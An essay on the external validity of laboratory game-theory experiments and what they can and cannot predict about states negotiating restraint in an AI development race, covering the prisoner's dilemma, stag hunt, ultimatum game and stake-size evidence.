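# Do laboratory games predict how states negotiate? External validity and forecasts of defection in AI diplomacy

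## Laboratory games and forecasts of defection

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Since the early 1950s, psychologists and economists have had people play small games based on it in laboratories, mostly ones in which each side can cooperate or cheat. Scholars of international relations use the mathematics, and increasingly the laboratory results, to argue about how governments will behave. Researchers who study a possible race between states to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do the same, because they want to know whether states will defect. In a game, defection means choosing the action that gains at the other side's expense. In diplomacy, it means refusing, evading or breaking an agreement. Whether students' choices in a laboratory bear on governments' choices is a question of external validity, the extent to which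 a finding holds for people, settings, treatments or outcomes other than those studied.

### The games

Most of the argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory because of its possible uses in nuclear strategy. The name came from Albert Tucker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he retold the puzzle with prison sentences for an audience of psychologists.

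Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen to a player: T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0 the table looks like this, A's payoff first:

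| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so a player who cares only about the numbers in the table defects without having to guess what the other will do. B faces the same table and reasons the same way, so both get 1 when they could each have gotten 3 by cooperating.

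The particular numbers don't matter to this result. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give it, and neither player needs to be malicious or even suspicious. A promise beforehand doesn't help either, unless somebody enforces it, because the table is the same after the promise as before. (The argument is about a single play. If the same players will meet again, the prospect of retaliation can change the answer.)

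Three other games come up often. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Here R is larger than T, so a player who is confident that the other will cooperate does best by cooperating too. Without that confidence, hunting hare is the safe choice.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a selfish proposer should offer next to nothing. In experiments, the most common offer is an even split, and proposers who ask for two-thirds or more run a serious risk of rejection.

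The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much of a private sum to put into a common pot, and the experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it out equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each dollar contributed returns only fifty cents to the player who gave it. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, yet if all four contributed everything, each would end with twice what they started with.

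### How an experiment runs

In a typical session, students sit at separate desks or screens. They read the rules, see the payoff table, and choose between two options, often with neutral labels. Each side is one person, and neither ever learns who the other is. At the end, the experimenter gives them a few dollars, or sometimes course credit, according to the points they earned.

*The Method of Experimental Economics* (2005) explains the bareness of these games in terms of internal validity. An experiment that tests a theory has to reproduce exactly the situation that the theory assumes. If the theory is about a single encounter, the experimenter can't let the same two people play each other repeatedly. Anonymity and fixed rules keep out the friendships, grudges and side deals that would turn the game into a different one. These are good reasons to use bare games to test game theory, but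 much weaker reasons to think that the results describe a summit.

The results depart from the theory. In long series of games that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965, slightly more than half of the choices on the first trial were cooperative. Colman (1979) reports this figure in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the early literature, and relays two possible explanations. The players may have started with some goodwill, or they may not yet have understood the payoff table. These explanations have opposite implications for diplomacy, since experienced negotiators could well share the goodwill but are less likely to share the confusion.

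### From a payoff table to a forecast

A forecast that states will defect on AI usually has the following structure, whether or not its author writes it out.

1. Reduce the situation to two states with two options each. Call the options "restrain" (accept limits on the development of advanced AI and keep to them) and "race".
2. Rank the four outcomes and give them numbers. Racing while the rival restrains brings a decisive lead, so it gets T=5. Mutual restraint is safe and gets 3. A race by both is dangerous and leaves neither ahead, which is worth 1. Restraining alone means falling behind, and that gets 0.
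3. Solve the game. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.
4. Predict that each state will race: it will refuse an agreement, or sign one and evade it.

Published models are more elaborate than this, but the core is similar. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, summarize a line of formal work in which the advantage of moving first makes unsafe development attractive to each competitor, even when it raises the probability of harm. (Their own contribution is to have volunteers play such a race.)

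Once step 2 is done, step 3 is arithmetic. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining is then worth 3q on average, and racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Racing is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q. So with these payoffs, the forecast is the same whatever a government believes about its rival, even if intelligence reports, diplomatic reassurance and a long record of good faith push q close to 1.

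*The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations* (Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues, 2017) divides a strategic model into actors and their environment, which consists of the available actions and who knows what. The behavioral research it surveys mostly revises the model's assumptions about the actors' preferences, beliefs and decision making.

Suppose a state's leaders dislike betraying a partner that has kept its word, and this dislike lowers their payoff for racing against a restrained rival by three points, from 5 to 2. Mutual restraint is now their favorite outcome, and they are in a stag hunt. Laboratory evidence that many people feel such a dislike, and how strongly, would therefore be relevant to the forecast, provided that it also applies to leaders.

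Once preferences have changed in this way, beliefs start to matter. Restraining is still worth 3q, but racing is now worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so restraint is better when q is above one half. These leaders will restrain if they think the rival is more likely than not to do the same, so it becomes worth studying how people form such expectations. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the Iraq War as a case in which beliefs explain much of the outcome. They argue that the Clinton and Bush administrations had similar information about Iraq, but that Bush administration officials held very different beliefs.

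The third source of error is the decision procedure. Step 3 assumes that someone compares the expected payoffs and picks the larger, but real decision makers may react to how an adviser frames the options or ignore news that doesn't fit their beliefs. According to the same account, Saddam Hussein failed to recognize repeated American signals that war was coming. Such errors can produce conflict where the game's solution has none, or restraint where the solution is a race.

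No laboratory game can supply the consequences that states actually face. Whether racing alone would beat mutual restraint depends on whether a lead in AI would last, whether the other side would detect cheating in time to respond, and whether an accident in one country would hurt both. Those are questions for engineers, economists and intelligence analysts. If a reckless winner would share in the disaster, T may fall below R, and the game is a stag hunt even for leaders with no scruples. If a race by both sides is worse for each than falling behind, the order becomes T > R > S > P. This game is called Chicken, and in it a state that is sure its rival will race does better to hold back.

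Even experimenters, who invent the situation themselves, can be wrong about how players value the outcomes. Colman describes a 1977 experiment by Young that used a story about a football captain and his coach as a prisoner's dilemma. The players' average ratings of the outcomes were 6.04 for R, 4.04 for T, 3.12 for P and 2.11 for S. On average they liked mutual cooperation best, so they had no temptation to defect against a cooperating partner, and the game was not a prisoner's dilemma for them. (Colman also has other criticisms of the study, including that Young didn't report how he had measured the ratings.) We should be at least as suspicious when an analyst assigns payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 to two governments from a distance.

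A purist could reply that the payoffs in a game already include everything the players care about, including guilt and reputation. Someone who cooperates out of conscience is therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and no experiment could show that rational players cooperate in one. That seems right by definition, but it doesn't justify the forecast of defection. A forecaster still has to derive the payoffs from consequences such as military advantage and accident risk, and doing so raises the same behavioral question.

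### The older dispute over experimental gaming

Doubts about the usefulness of these experiments are nearly as old as the experiments. Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958) reported six experiments and analyses on how well the theory fitted the behavior of people playing or bargaining, and proposed amendments to the theory, such as a "split-the-difference" principle for deals like the sale of a used car. Lave's *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1960) attributed contradictory prisoner's dilemma results to differences in technique, since economists and psychologists had different interests and ran the game differently.

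The economist Thomas Schelling thought that experiments could help the study of international bargaining. In *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, Schelling (1961) started from existing political games, in which scholars and policy analysts played countries in something like a Berlin crisis, and proposed a more formal game. He noted that Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann, in a RAND paper on war gaming, disagreed with him about whether games can yield empirical evidence even in principle. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling wrote that nobody can deduce which tacit understandings two adversaries will recognize, any more than one can prove that a joke will be funny, a line Crawford uses as an epigraph in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*. This argument supports using experiments to study beliefs, but not inferring a state's payoffs from those in a laboratory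 game.

In the same year, Iklé and Leites (1961), working at RAND, were more skeptical in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*. They found game models of limited use for political negotiation, good at best for some broad generalizations. The paper's title contains a serious objection to the four-step forecast. If negotiating changes how much each side values the outcomes, the numbers in step 2 will change while the analyst is solving the game.

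The experiments multiplied anyway, and *2 × 2 games played once* (Guyer and Rapoport, 1972) mentions a bibliography of some 1,000 items. Rapoport, who edited the gaming section of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, was also the best-known opponent of generalizing from the results. According to Colman, he thought behavior in abstract games was interesting enough to study for itself and saw no reason to expect the same laws to govern the laboratory and the outside world.

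Charlan Nemeth's 1972 critique was harsher. Colman quotes her view that players' seemingly irrational behavior was due mainly to the "essential incomprehensibility of the situation", which she blamed largely on their inability to communicate. Some evidence supports her, since Messé (1971) found that instructions that made the game easier to understand raised cooperation. Players also respond to how the experimenter displays the payoffs. Without changing the game, an experimenter can present a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 18, 12, 6 and 0 as a choice to either give the other player 12 or keep 6 for oneself. Several studies in Colman's review found unusually high cooperation with displays of this kind. Results that depend this much on the display are a weak basis for predicting how often governments will cooperate.

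Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel disagreed with Rapoport in their review *Twenty Years of Experimental Gaming* (1977). In the passages that Colman quotes, they hold that there is continuity between the laboratory and the real world, and that researchers should try to generalize because working out where a generalization fails suggests new hypotheses and experiments. In *Fun and Games*, Schlenker and Bonoma (1978) argued that resemblance to real conflicts is a test for theories of conflict, not for the games used to study them. This is an adequate defense of the experimenters, but a forecast about states still needs a theory that passes the test.

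Pruitt and Kimmel's advice is the more useful for forecasting, and following it means being specific about how a negotiation between states differs from a session in the laboratory:

| | Typical experiment | Negotiation between states over AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | A few dollars or course credit, with payoffs in a printed table | Security, wealth and possibly survival, with payoffs that the parties themselves dispute |
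| Players | Mostly students | Officials, many with long experience of bargaining |
| Who decides | One person on each side | Leaders, ministries, legislatures and advisers who disagree with one another |
| Audience | Nobody who knows the player's name | Voters, political rivals, allies and adversaries who can reward or punish a choice |
| Time | A session of an hour or two | Years of dealings with no agreed last round |
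| Rules | The experimenter sets the options and enforces the payoffs | Negotiators can add inspections, offer side payments or walk out |

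## What can be carried over from a laboratory to a negotiation

The differences between a laboratory session and a summit matter more for some of the findings a forecaster might borrow than for others. "Half cooperate" is a level, meaning how often people do something. "Monitoring raises cooperation" is a direction of effect, meaning whether a change in conditions makes a behavior more or less common. "People match what the rival did" is a mechanism, meaning the process that produces the behavior. An experiment can be badly wrong about the level among governments and still be right about the direction.

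### Levels, directions and mechanisms

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory studies aim to find only the direction of an effect rather than its size. An experimenter who compares two kinds of auction, for example, wants to know which one brings the seller more money. Few experimental economists, they write, would expect the size of the difference to be the same outside the laboratory, or even in another laboratory where important conditions had changed. The economists who tested designs for the US government's radio spectrum auctions likewise expected the general principles to hold in the real auctions and weren't trying to estimate amounts.

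To explain why directions travel more easily, Kessler and Vesterlund use a framework from Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*. Write the outcome as a function of everything that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

Let Y be the rate of cooperation and X₁ the strictness of monitoring. The other variables include the stakes, the kind of people and the audience. The experimenter varies X₁ and holds the rest at their laboratory values, which are very different from their values in a negotiation.

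For the size of the effect to carry over, f has to be separable in X₁, meaning that the effect of monitoring doesn't depend on the other variables. Y also has to be linear in X₁, because a treaty may start from a different amount of monitoring than the experiment did. The direction of the effect carries over under much weaker conditions. More monitoring must never lower cooperation in the laboratory, and changing the other variables must not reverse the relationship.

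Suppose that inspections raise cooperation from 40 to 60 percent in the laboratory. If they have the same effect between governments, they add 20 percentage points there too. If high stakes halve the effect, they add only 10, and a forecaster who relied on the laboratory result would be wrong about the size of the effect but right about its direction. The forecaster would be wrong about the direction only if something about governments made inspections reduce cooperation. This could happen if inspectors' visits exposed military secrets and states left the agreement as a result.

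Carrying over a rate of cooperation requires stronger assumptions than carrying over the effect of a cause such as monitoring. Even if the rate f splits into g(X₁) + h(X₂, …, Xₙ), where X₁ is monitoring, so that the effect of monitoring depends on g alone, the rate still includes h. A finding that half of players cooperate therefore carries over only if all the other causes add up to the same total in a negotiation as in a room of students. There is no reason to expect that, since levels of cooperation can change a lot within one experiment. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, put the typical contribution in a one-shot public goods game at roughly half of what players have. When the game has many rounds, many players' contributions fall toward zero.

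A single mechanism can produce opposite outcomes. Players who match their rival will cooperate if the rival cooperates and defect if it defects. If governments do the same, the mechanism has carried over, even if they cooperate at a different rate from the laboratory players. To forecast what a government will do, we also need to know what its rival did, whether the government could see it, and whether some other process outweighs the matching.

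Outside the laboratory, a second process can outweigh the effect an experiment found, as with violent films. Laboratory studies have often found that these films arouse aggression. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes work by Dahl and DellaVigna, who pointed out that people in a cinema spend a few hours there in which they could otherwise have been violent. This effect is larger than the arousal, so the films reduce violence outside the laboratory, even though the mechanism found inside it may be real.

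### A model of money and morals

The condition that nothing may "reverse the relationship" is hard to check without some idea of what the other variables do. Levitt and List offer one. Their subject is the class of games, including the ultimatum and public goods games, that economists use to measure how much people care about fairness and about others. They write the utility of person *i* as

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

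Here *a* is the action the person chooses and *v* is the stakes. W is the utility from the action's effect on the person's wealth. M is the action's moral cost or benefit, which also depends on *n*, the strength of the social norms or laws against the action, and *s*, how closely others scrutinize it. The stakes affect M as well as W because an action usually does more harm to others when more is at stake.

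The predictions are easiest to see for a player who can only cooperate or defect. Let G(v) be the extra wealth from defecting, and C(v, n, s) the moral cost of doing so. The player defects when G(v) is larger than C(v, n, s).

A stronger norm raises the cost of defecting (C) without changing the gain (G), so it lowers defection. Experimenters can change the norm without changing the payoffs. Levitt and List cite a study by Ross and Ward in which the rate of defection in a prisoner's dilemma varied widely depending on whether the game was called "Community" or "Wall Street". Players also bring norms with them. When researchers ran these games in 15 small-scale societies, the Orma recognized the public goods game as a *harambee*, their custom of collecting contributions for a road or a school, and gave generously. Similarly, an official who thinks of AI talks as arms control will bring different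 norms to them than one who thinks of them as trade talks, and those norms can't be read from the payoff table.

More scrutiny also raises C. One piece of evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum and the other has to take whatever comes. In an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, 22 of 48 players gave away at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions. When the procedure kept even the experimenter from knowing who had chosen what, 12 of 77 did. (Levitt and List add that two other teams have collected data that cast doubt on this result.)

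Higher stakes raise both the gain from defecting (G) and its moral cost (C), so the equation alone doesn't determine whether they make defection more likely. Suppose the gain equals the stakes, v, and the moral cost is 6 + 0.2v. At stakes of $5, the moral cost is $7 and the player cooperates. At $50, it is only $16 and the same player defects. But if the moral cost is 1.2v, it exceeds the gain at every level of stakes and the player never defects. Levitt and List expect the first pattern in most cases but say it need not always hold. It is uncertain which pattern would apply to an agreement on advanced AI, because the harm a violation could do to others might grow as fast as the violator's advantage. Experiments with larger sums give only partial guidance on this question.

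If the choice raises no moral concerns, M drops out, the person maximizes wealth, and the model gives no reason to distrust laboratory results. Al-Ubaydli and List point to Vernon Smith's auction experiments of 1962, in which prices came close to the competitive level after a few rounds of trading. List later found a similar tendency among real traders who bargained face to face with no auctioneer.

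List also ran the most direct test of the scrutiny term, with dealers in sports cards. A buyer offered a price, and the dealer chose how good a card to hand over. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, although the rules didn't require it. List then sent buyers to dealers on the floor of a card show, where the dealers didn't know anyone was recording their behavior. If a dealer thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, the card's quality depended little on the price. Dealers reliably gave high-quality cards only when someone could verify the quality and a longer relationship was possible.

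The level of generosity in the laboratory therefore did not reliably predict the level in the market, even with the same kind of dealers and the same goods. In both settings, however, generosity depended on being observed. That dependence should be more useful than the level for forecasting behavior under arms agreements, since it implies that a partner's apparent goodwill at the table is weak evidence of what it will do where nobody can check.

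Levitt and List argue that laboratory experiments exaggerate cooperation compared with many markets, where the stakes are large and the traders anonymous. They also say that experiments may understate it where scrutiny is greater, such as on television, or where the parties know each other and can talk freely. A negotiation between states has far higher stakes than an experiment, which probably pushes toward defection. It also gets far more scrutiny, which pushes toward cooperation if the people watching disapprove of defection. Experiments could therefore either overstate or understate cooperation between states.

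The model does suggest a difference between kinds of defection. A government that publicly refuses an agreement does so under full scrutiny. One that signs and then trains a forbidden system in secret faces very little, unless it expects to be caught. If the observers favor restraint, scrutiny should discourage open refusal more than hidden evasion, so a forecast needs separate probabilities for the two. (If voters at home admire defiance, scrutiny works in the other direction, and open refusal becomes more attractive.)

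### The replies

Colin Camerer, an experimental economist, wrote the best-known reply to Levitt and List. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, he separates a "policy view" of experiments from a "science view". He reportedly holds that predicting what a policy will do in a particular place requires external validity, but that asking whether the laboratory generalizes to the field is a distraction for someone looking for general principles of behavior. Kessler and Vesterlund find this too strong. They argue that general principles ought to apply in other environments with similar characteristics, so even a purely scientific experiment implies that the direction of its result will hold elsewhere.

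Camerer's distinction doesn't help a forecaster, because predicting whether two governments will keep an agreement clearly falls under the policy view.

Two of his other claims bear more directly on the forecast. He argues that the laboratory features that worry critics aren't essential, except that subjects know someone is observing them. An experimenter can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or add context. He also says that no replicated evidence shows laboratory results failing to generalize when experimenters have deliberately matched the laboratory closely to the field.

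Al-Ubaydli and List reject both. They say experimenters can't design recruitment away, because people have to agree to take part. They cite Slonim and colleagues, who started from 892 economics students and compared those who came to a laboratory experiment with those who didn't. The participants had less money to spend and more free time, were more interested in economics, and volunteered for good causes more often. For replicated failures, Al-Ubaydli and List point to several studies besides List's in which people behave less generously once nobody is watching. In one, by Winking and Mizer, people gave substantial amounts in a laboratory dictator game, but every participant in a field version kept all the money.

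Camerer reanalyzed a subset of List's card data with different statistical tests and found that some of the differences were then only marginally significant. Al-Ubaydli and List answer that he threw out a large part of the data, including the data showing that dealers at the show did not provide higher quality for a higher price before anyone had announced a grading service. List is defending his own experiment, but the objection seems fair because the experiment was designed to compare many conditions.

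Whether or not Camerer's claim about matched laboratories is right, it can't support a forecast about AI diplomacy, because nobody can closely match a laboratory to a negotiation between two nuclear powers. Al-Ubaydli and List prefer natural field experiments, in which people go about their usual business without knowing that they are in an experiment, but no researcher can randomly assign inspection regimes to unsuspecting governments. They accept that ethics, cost and feasibility rule out such experiments for many questions. One of their examples is the effect of interest rates on inflation, which they say only a laboratory economy can address.

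Falk and Heckman reply that an experiment is informative on its own if it mirrors both the question and the population of interest, but that applying its findings anywhere else requires a model. As Al-Ubaydli and List report the argument, the assumption that effects are separable is no more plausible for a field experiment than for a laboratory one. A field experiment on sports-card dealers therefore also needs a model before its findings can be applied to diplomats.

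Al-Ubaydli and List distinguish three attitudes to a result. A reader who assumes zero generalizability changes her mind only about the exact conditions studied. If she assumes local generalizability, she also changes it about very similar conditions, which is reasonable if effects vary smoothly. If she assumes global generalizability, she applies the result to very different conditions too, on the assumption that even a large change in conditions makes little difference to the effect. Al-Ubaydli and List say that Falk and Heckman's point applies only to global generalizability. If results generalize only locally, a field experiment is more useful than a laboratory one, because its results apply to similar real markets, while laboratory results apply only to similar artificial settings.

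Negotiating a treaty on advanced AI is very different from playing a laboratory game, and about as different from trading in a field experiment at a card show. Any inference from either to the treaty is global, and by Al-Ubaydli and List's own analysis neither kind of experiment is demonstrably better for such inferences. Falk and Heckman are therefore right, in this case, that a forecaster needs a model of how the conditions matter, whichever kind of experiment the evidence comes from.

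### The same people inside and outside the laboratory

Another way to test a game is to see whether people who are generous in it are also generous elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did this in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (2015) with 363 volunteers, mostly current and former University of London students, who each came to the laboratory on three days of the same week.

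On the first day they filled in a questionnaire about 20 kinds of helpful behavior, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day they played seven one-shot games for money: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public goods game. (In the trust game, the first player sends money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to send back.) On the third day they did an unrelated task and collected £30 in notes and coins, chosen to give everyone small change.

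The main test began as participants left the laboratory, about one every three minutes. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests of each participant: help carrying two boxes downstairs, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research. Of those asked, 88 percent helped with the boxes and 70 percent lent their phones. Between a third and 58 percent gave money, depending on the cause.

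Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez then correlated eight decisions from the games with six field measures, the sixth of which combined the three collections. One of the 48 correlations was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. It was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount that first players sent in the trust game and donations to the children's charity, and the researchers suspect it is a fluke. That seems right, since 48 tests at this level would produce two or three significant results by chance even if no link existed. The game decisions were slightly more closely related to the questionnaire. Three of the eight correlated with the total score, none of them above 0.2.

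Earlier studies were more encouraging, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez doubt that their mix of positive and null results is representative. Most of those studies compared one game with one behavior, and researchers and journals both prefer publishing a correlation to publishing a null result.

The result does not rule out a link, because the field samples were small. Between 44 and 73 people faced each situation, and some of the game decisions came from only half of them. A correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant with 50 people, and about 0.4 with 25, so modest links would have gone undetected.

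The other reason is measurement error. One choice in one game is a noisy sign of how generous somebody is, and so is one response to a man with boxes, who may have asked just as the person was running late. Call the reliability of a measure the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. The correlation we observe is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

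Suppose, for illustration, that the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the game and 0.3 for the field situation. The observed correlation would then be 0.17. If everyone played the game five times and the researchers averaged the results, the game's reliability would rise to 0.77, but the observed correlation would be only 0.24, too small to reach significance with 50 people.

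Noise in the games can't be the whole explanation. Two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were significant, and six were above 0.4, so the games measured something consistent about the players. The data can't show whether that was only how people play games or whether the field situations were the noisy part.

Correcting for measurement error helps forecasters less than it appears to, because it estimates the correlation between two underlying traits, while a forecaster has to predict a single act. In the example above, even a perfectly reliable game would correlate at only 0.27 with one field decision and explain about 7 percent of the variation in it. So if an analyst got a foreign minister to play a trust game, the result should hardly change the forecast of what that minister will do at one summit.

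These correlations are about differences between people and don't test whether a condition changes behavior in the same direction in both settings. If being watched made everyone more generous both in games and on the street, the direction would carry over even if the people who gave most in one setting were not those who gave most in the other. The amounts people give can also fail to carry over, even when they correlate. Levitt and List describe a study by Benz and Meier in which students' donations in the laboratory correlated somewhat with their donations outside it, but students who gave nothing to the charities in the two years after the experiment had donated more than half of their money to them in the laboratory.

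### Communication as a test case

In the previous section, Nemeth blamed much of the odd behavior in these games on players' inability to talk. If communication raises cooperation, a forecaster might argue that summits, hotlines and scientific exchanges make restraint on AI more likely. This claim is about the direction of the effect, so it needs only the weaker assumptions. But external validity covers people, treatments, outcomes and settings, and a difference between the laboratory and the negotiation in any of these could reverse the effect.

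Of the differences between a laboratory and a negotiation, the difference in participants is the least worrying. Officials have more practice than students at bluffing and at spotting a bluff, which could shrink the effect of talk, but it's hard to see why experience alone would make talk harmful. The reason talk works matters more. If it helps students because they hadn't understood the payoff table, officials who already understand it will gain nothing. If it works by changing what each side expects the other to do, it can sway leaders who dislike betraying a partner, but not leaders with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, who race whatever they expect the other side to do.

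The first problem with the claim is that the treatment differs between the two settings. In an experiment, "communication" may mean a few minutes of conversation between two people about a game whose payoffs they both know. Between governments, it includes threats, demands, speeches for domestic audiences and talks that one side prolongs to gain time. Some of these plausibly lower cooperation. If the AI race is a game of Chicken, each government gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, since the other will then hold back, and a hotline is well suited to sending that message.

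Laboratory outcomes also don't carry over neatly to negotiations. A laboratory player either cooperates or defects, and the experimenter records the choice at once, whereas a government can refuse to sign, sign and comply, or sign and cheat. Suppose that without talks, two states out of ten sign a limit on AI training and both comply, while after talks, eight sign and four comply. The talks have doubled the number of states that comply, but they have also cut compliance among signatories from 100 to 50 percent and raised the number of signatories that cheat from zero to four. Fewer states refuse to sign and more cheat, so whether communication raises cooperation depends on which outcome the forecaster is predicting.

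Settings differ mainly in whether anyone can see or punish a broken promise. Al-Ubaydli and List report an experiment by List that comes unusually close to this problem. Sellers in open-air markets had secretly agreed to keep prices up, and List had a source among them. A seller who quietly sold below the agreed price was defecting. List compared students in the laboratory, market sellers in controlled versions of the situation, and sellers in the actual market who didn't know they were in an experiment.

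The unobserved sellers cheated on their agreements more often than sellers did in any of the controlled versions with realistic context. The bare laboratory game with neutral wording best predicted the overall cheating rate in the market. The best predictor of an individual seller's cheating was how often that seller had cheated in the versions with more context, though this result is based on only 17 people. Because cheating requires an agreement, these rates don't show whether talking helped. They do suggest that a promise made under observation is less reliable once the observer leaves, which matters a good deal for an AI agreement without inspections.

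Experimenters could test the direction of the effect more severely than a level of cooperation, because the size of the effect need not stay the same. They could repeat the communication experiment while varying each of the four dimensions and check whether cooperation still rises. Ten more student samples would add little. More useful versions would let players send threats as well as promises, have one person make a promise and another decide whether to keep it, let players hide a defection for several rounds, and record signing separately from compliance. If talk raised compliance in all of these versions, a forecaster would have a decent reason to expect it to do so between governments. If talk lowered compliance only when defection was easy to hide, the forecast would depend on how well each side can verify what the other is training.

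## Small stakes and abstract payoffs

Critics of laboratory games object that the stakes are small and that the payoff table doesn't represent any particular situation. Experimenters have responded to the first objection by raising the stakes, in one case to about a year's income, and to the second by telling players what situation the game represents.

### Why larger payoffs might change nothing

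In theory, raising the stakes often doesn't change which choice is better. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, racing is worth 1 + q more than restraining if the rival restrains with probability q. Making every payoff k times as large increases this advantage to k(1 + q), which is still positive.

The same is true of any other game if the players are self-interested and risk-neutral, meaning that each cares only about his own average payoff. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the order of these averages. Each player's best reply to the other therefore stays the same, and so does the equilibrium, the combination of choices from which neither can gain by switching alone.

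We need to assume risk neutrality in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting yields a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Stag hunt players who become more cautious as the sums grow may switch from the stag to the safe hare without having become any greedier.

Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2017), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, survey how theorists have accounted for an effect of stakes. One approach lets players make mistakes, which cost more when the stakes are high, so players think harder and come closer to the theoretical solution. The other lets players care about something besides money. In a model that Matthew Rabin published in 1993, the satisfaction of repaying kindness with kindness is limited while the value of money is not, so money matters more once the stakes are high enough. Levitt and List's model implies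 the same in most cases.

The leaders in the first section disliked betraying a faithful partner, which lowered the value of betrayal to them by three points. If that reduction stays fixed while every material payoff is multiplied by k, betrayal is worth 5k − 3 and mutual restraint is worth 3k. They then prefer restraint only while k is below 1.5, and above that they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction grows in proportion to the stakes, betrayal is worth 5k − 3k, or 2k, and they prefer mutual restraint at any scale. Game theory can't determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

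### A year's income in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a good test of whether the size of the stakes matters, because a responder who rejects an unfair offer gives up money. If responders stop rejecting unfair offers when they would lose more, they are giving fairness less weight relative to money.

Most of the earlier experiments had found little change. One weakness of these experiments is that proposers rarely make very unfair offers, so responders have little to reject. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, with stakes of $10 and $100, in which responders rejected only one offer in 39 games.

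*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) starts from the intuition that many people might turn down 1 percent of ten dollars, but fewer would turn down 1 percent of ten million. The researchers recruited 458 people in eight villages in northeast India, each of whom played once, for 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees. Other experiments had lacked low offers, so the instructions explained to proposers why a responder ought to accept almost anything. As a result, 88 percent of offers were below 30 percent of the sum.

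Karagözoğlu and Urhan give the rejection rates for one of the experiment's treatments:

| Sum to divide | Roughly equal to | Offers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 rupees | 1.6 hours' pay | 46% |
| 200 rupees | 16 hours' pay | 36% |
| 2,000 rupees | 160 hours' pay | 20% |
| 20,000 rupees | 1,600 hours' pay | 0% |

Rejections fell as the stakes rose, even though proposers offered a smaller share at each higher stake. A responder who would be insulted by a fifth of 20 rupees has more reason to accept a fifth of 20,000, which is about two months' full-time pay.

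*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, reports one rejection in 24 games at the highest stake and rejections of more than a quarter of offers at the next highest. With only 24 games, the true rejection rate at the highest stake could be as high as one in five. Many villagers still refused offers when the stake was about a month's income, which is more than any ordinary laboratory could afford.

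Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth had found a milder version of the same pattern in Slovakia, with stakes of 2.5, 12.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. According to Karagözoğlu and Urhan, as the stakes rose, responders rejected 25.6, 16 and then 13.6 percent of offers of less than half. Inexperienced proposers made similar offers at all three stakes, but over ten rounds, proposers playing for the most money gradually learned to offer less.

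The largest body of evidence is about offers. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 31 comparisons from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants playing for real money. They measured the difference between average offers at low and high stakes in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. In the ultimatum game the effect was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14. In the dictator game, higher stakes reduced giving by 0.145 standard deviations. This reduction seems to grow with the gap between the stakes, and the fitted line puts it at 0.44 when the high stakes are a hundred times the low ones.

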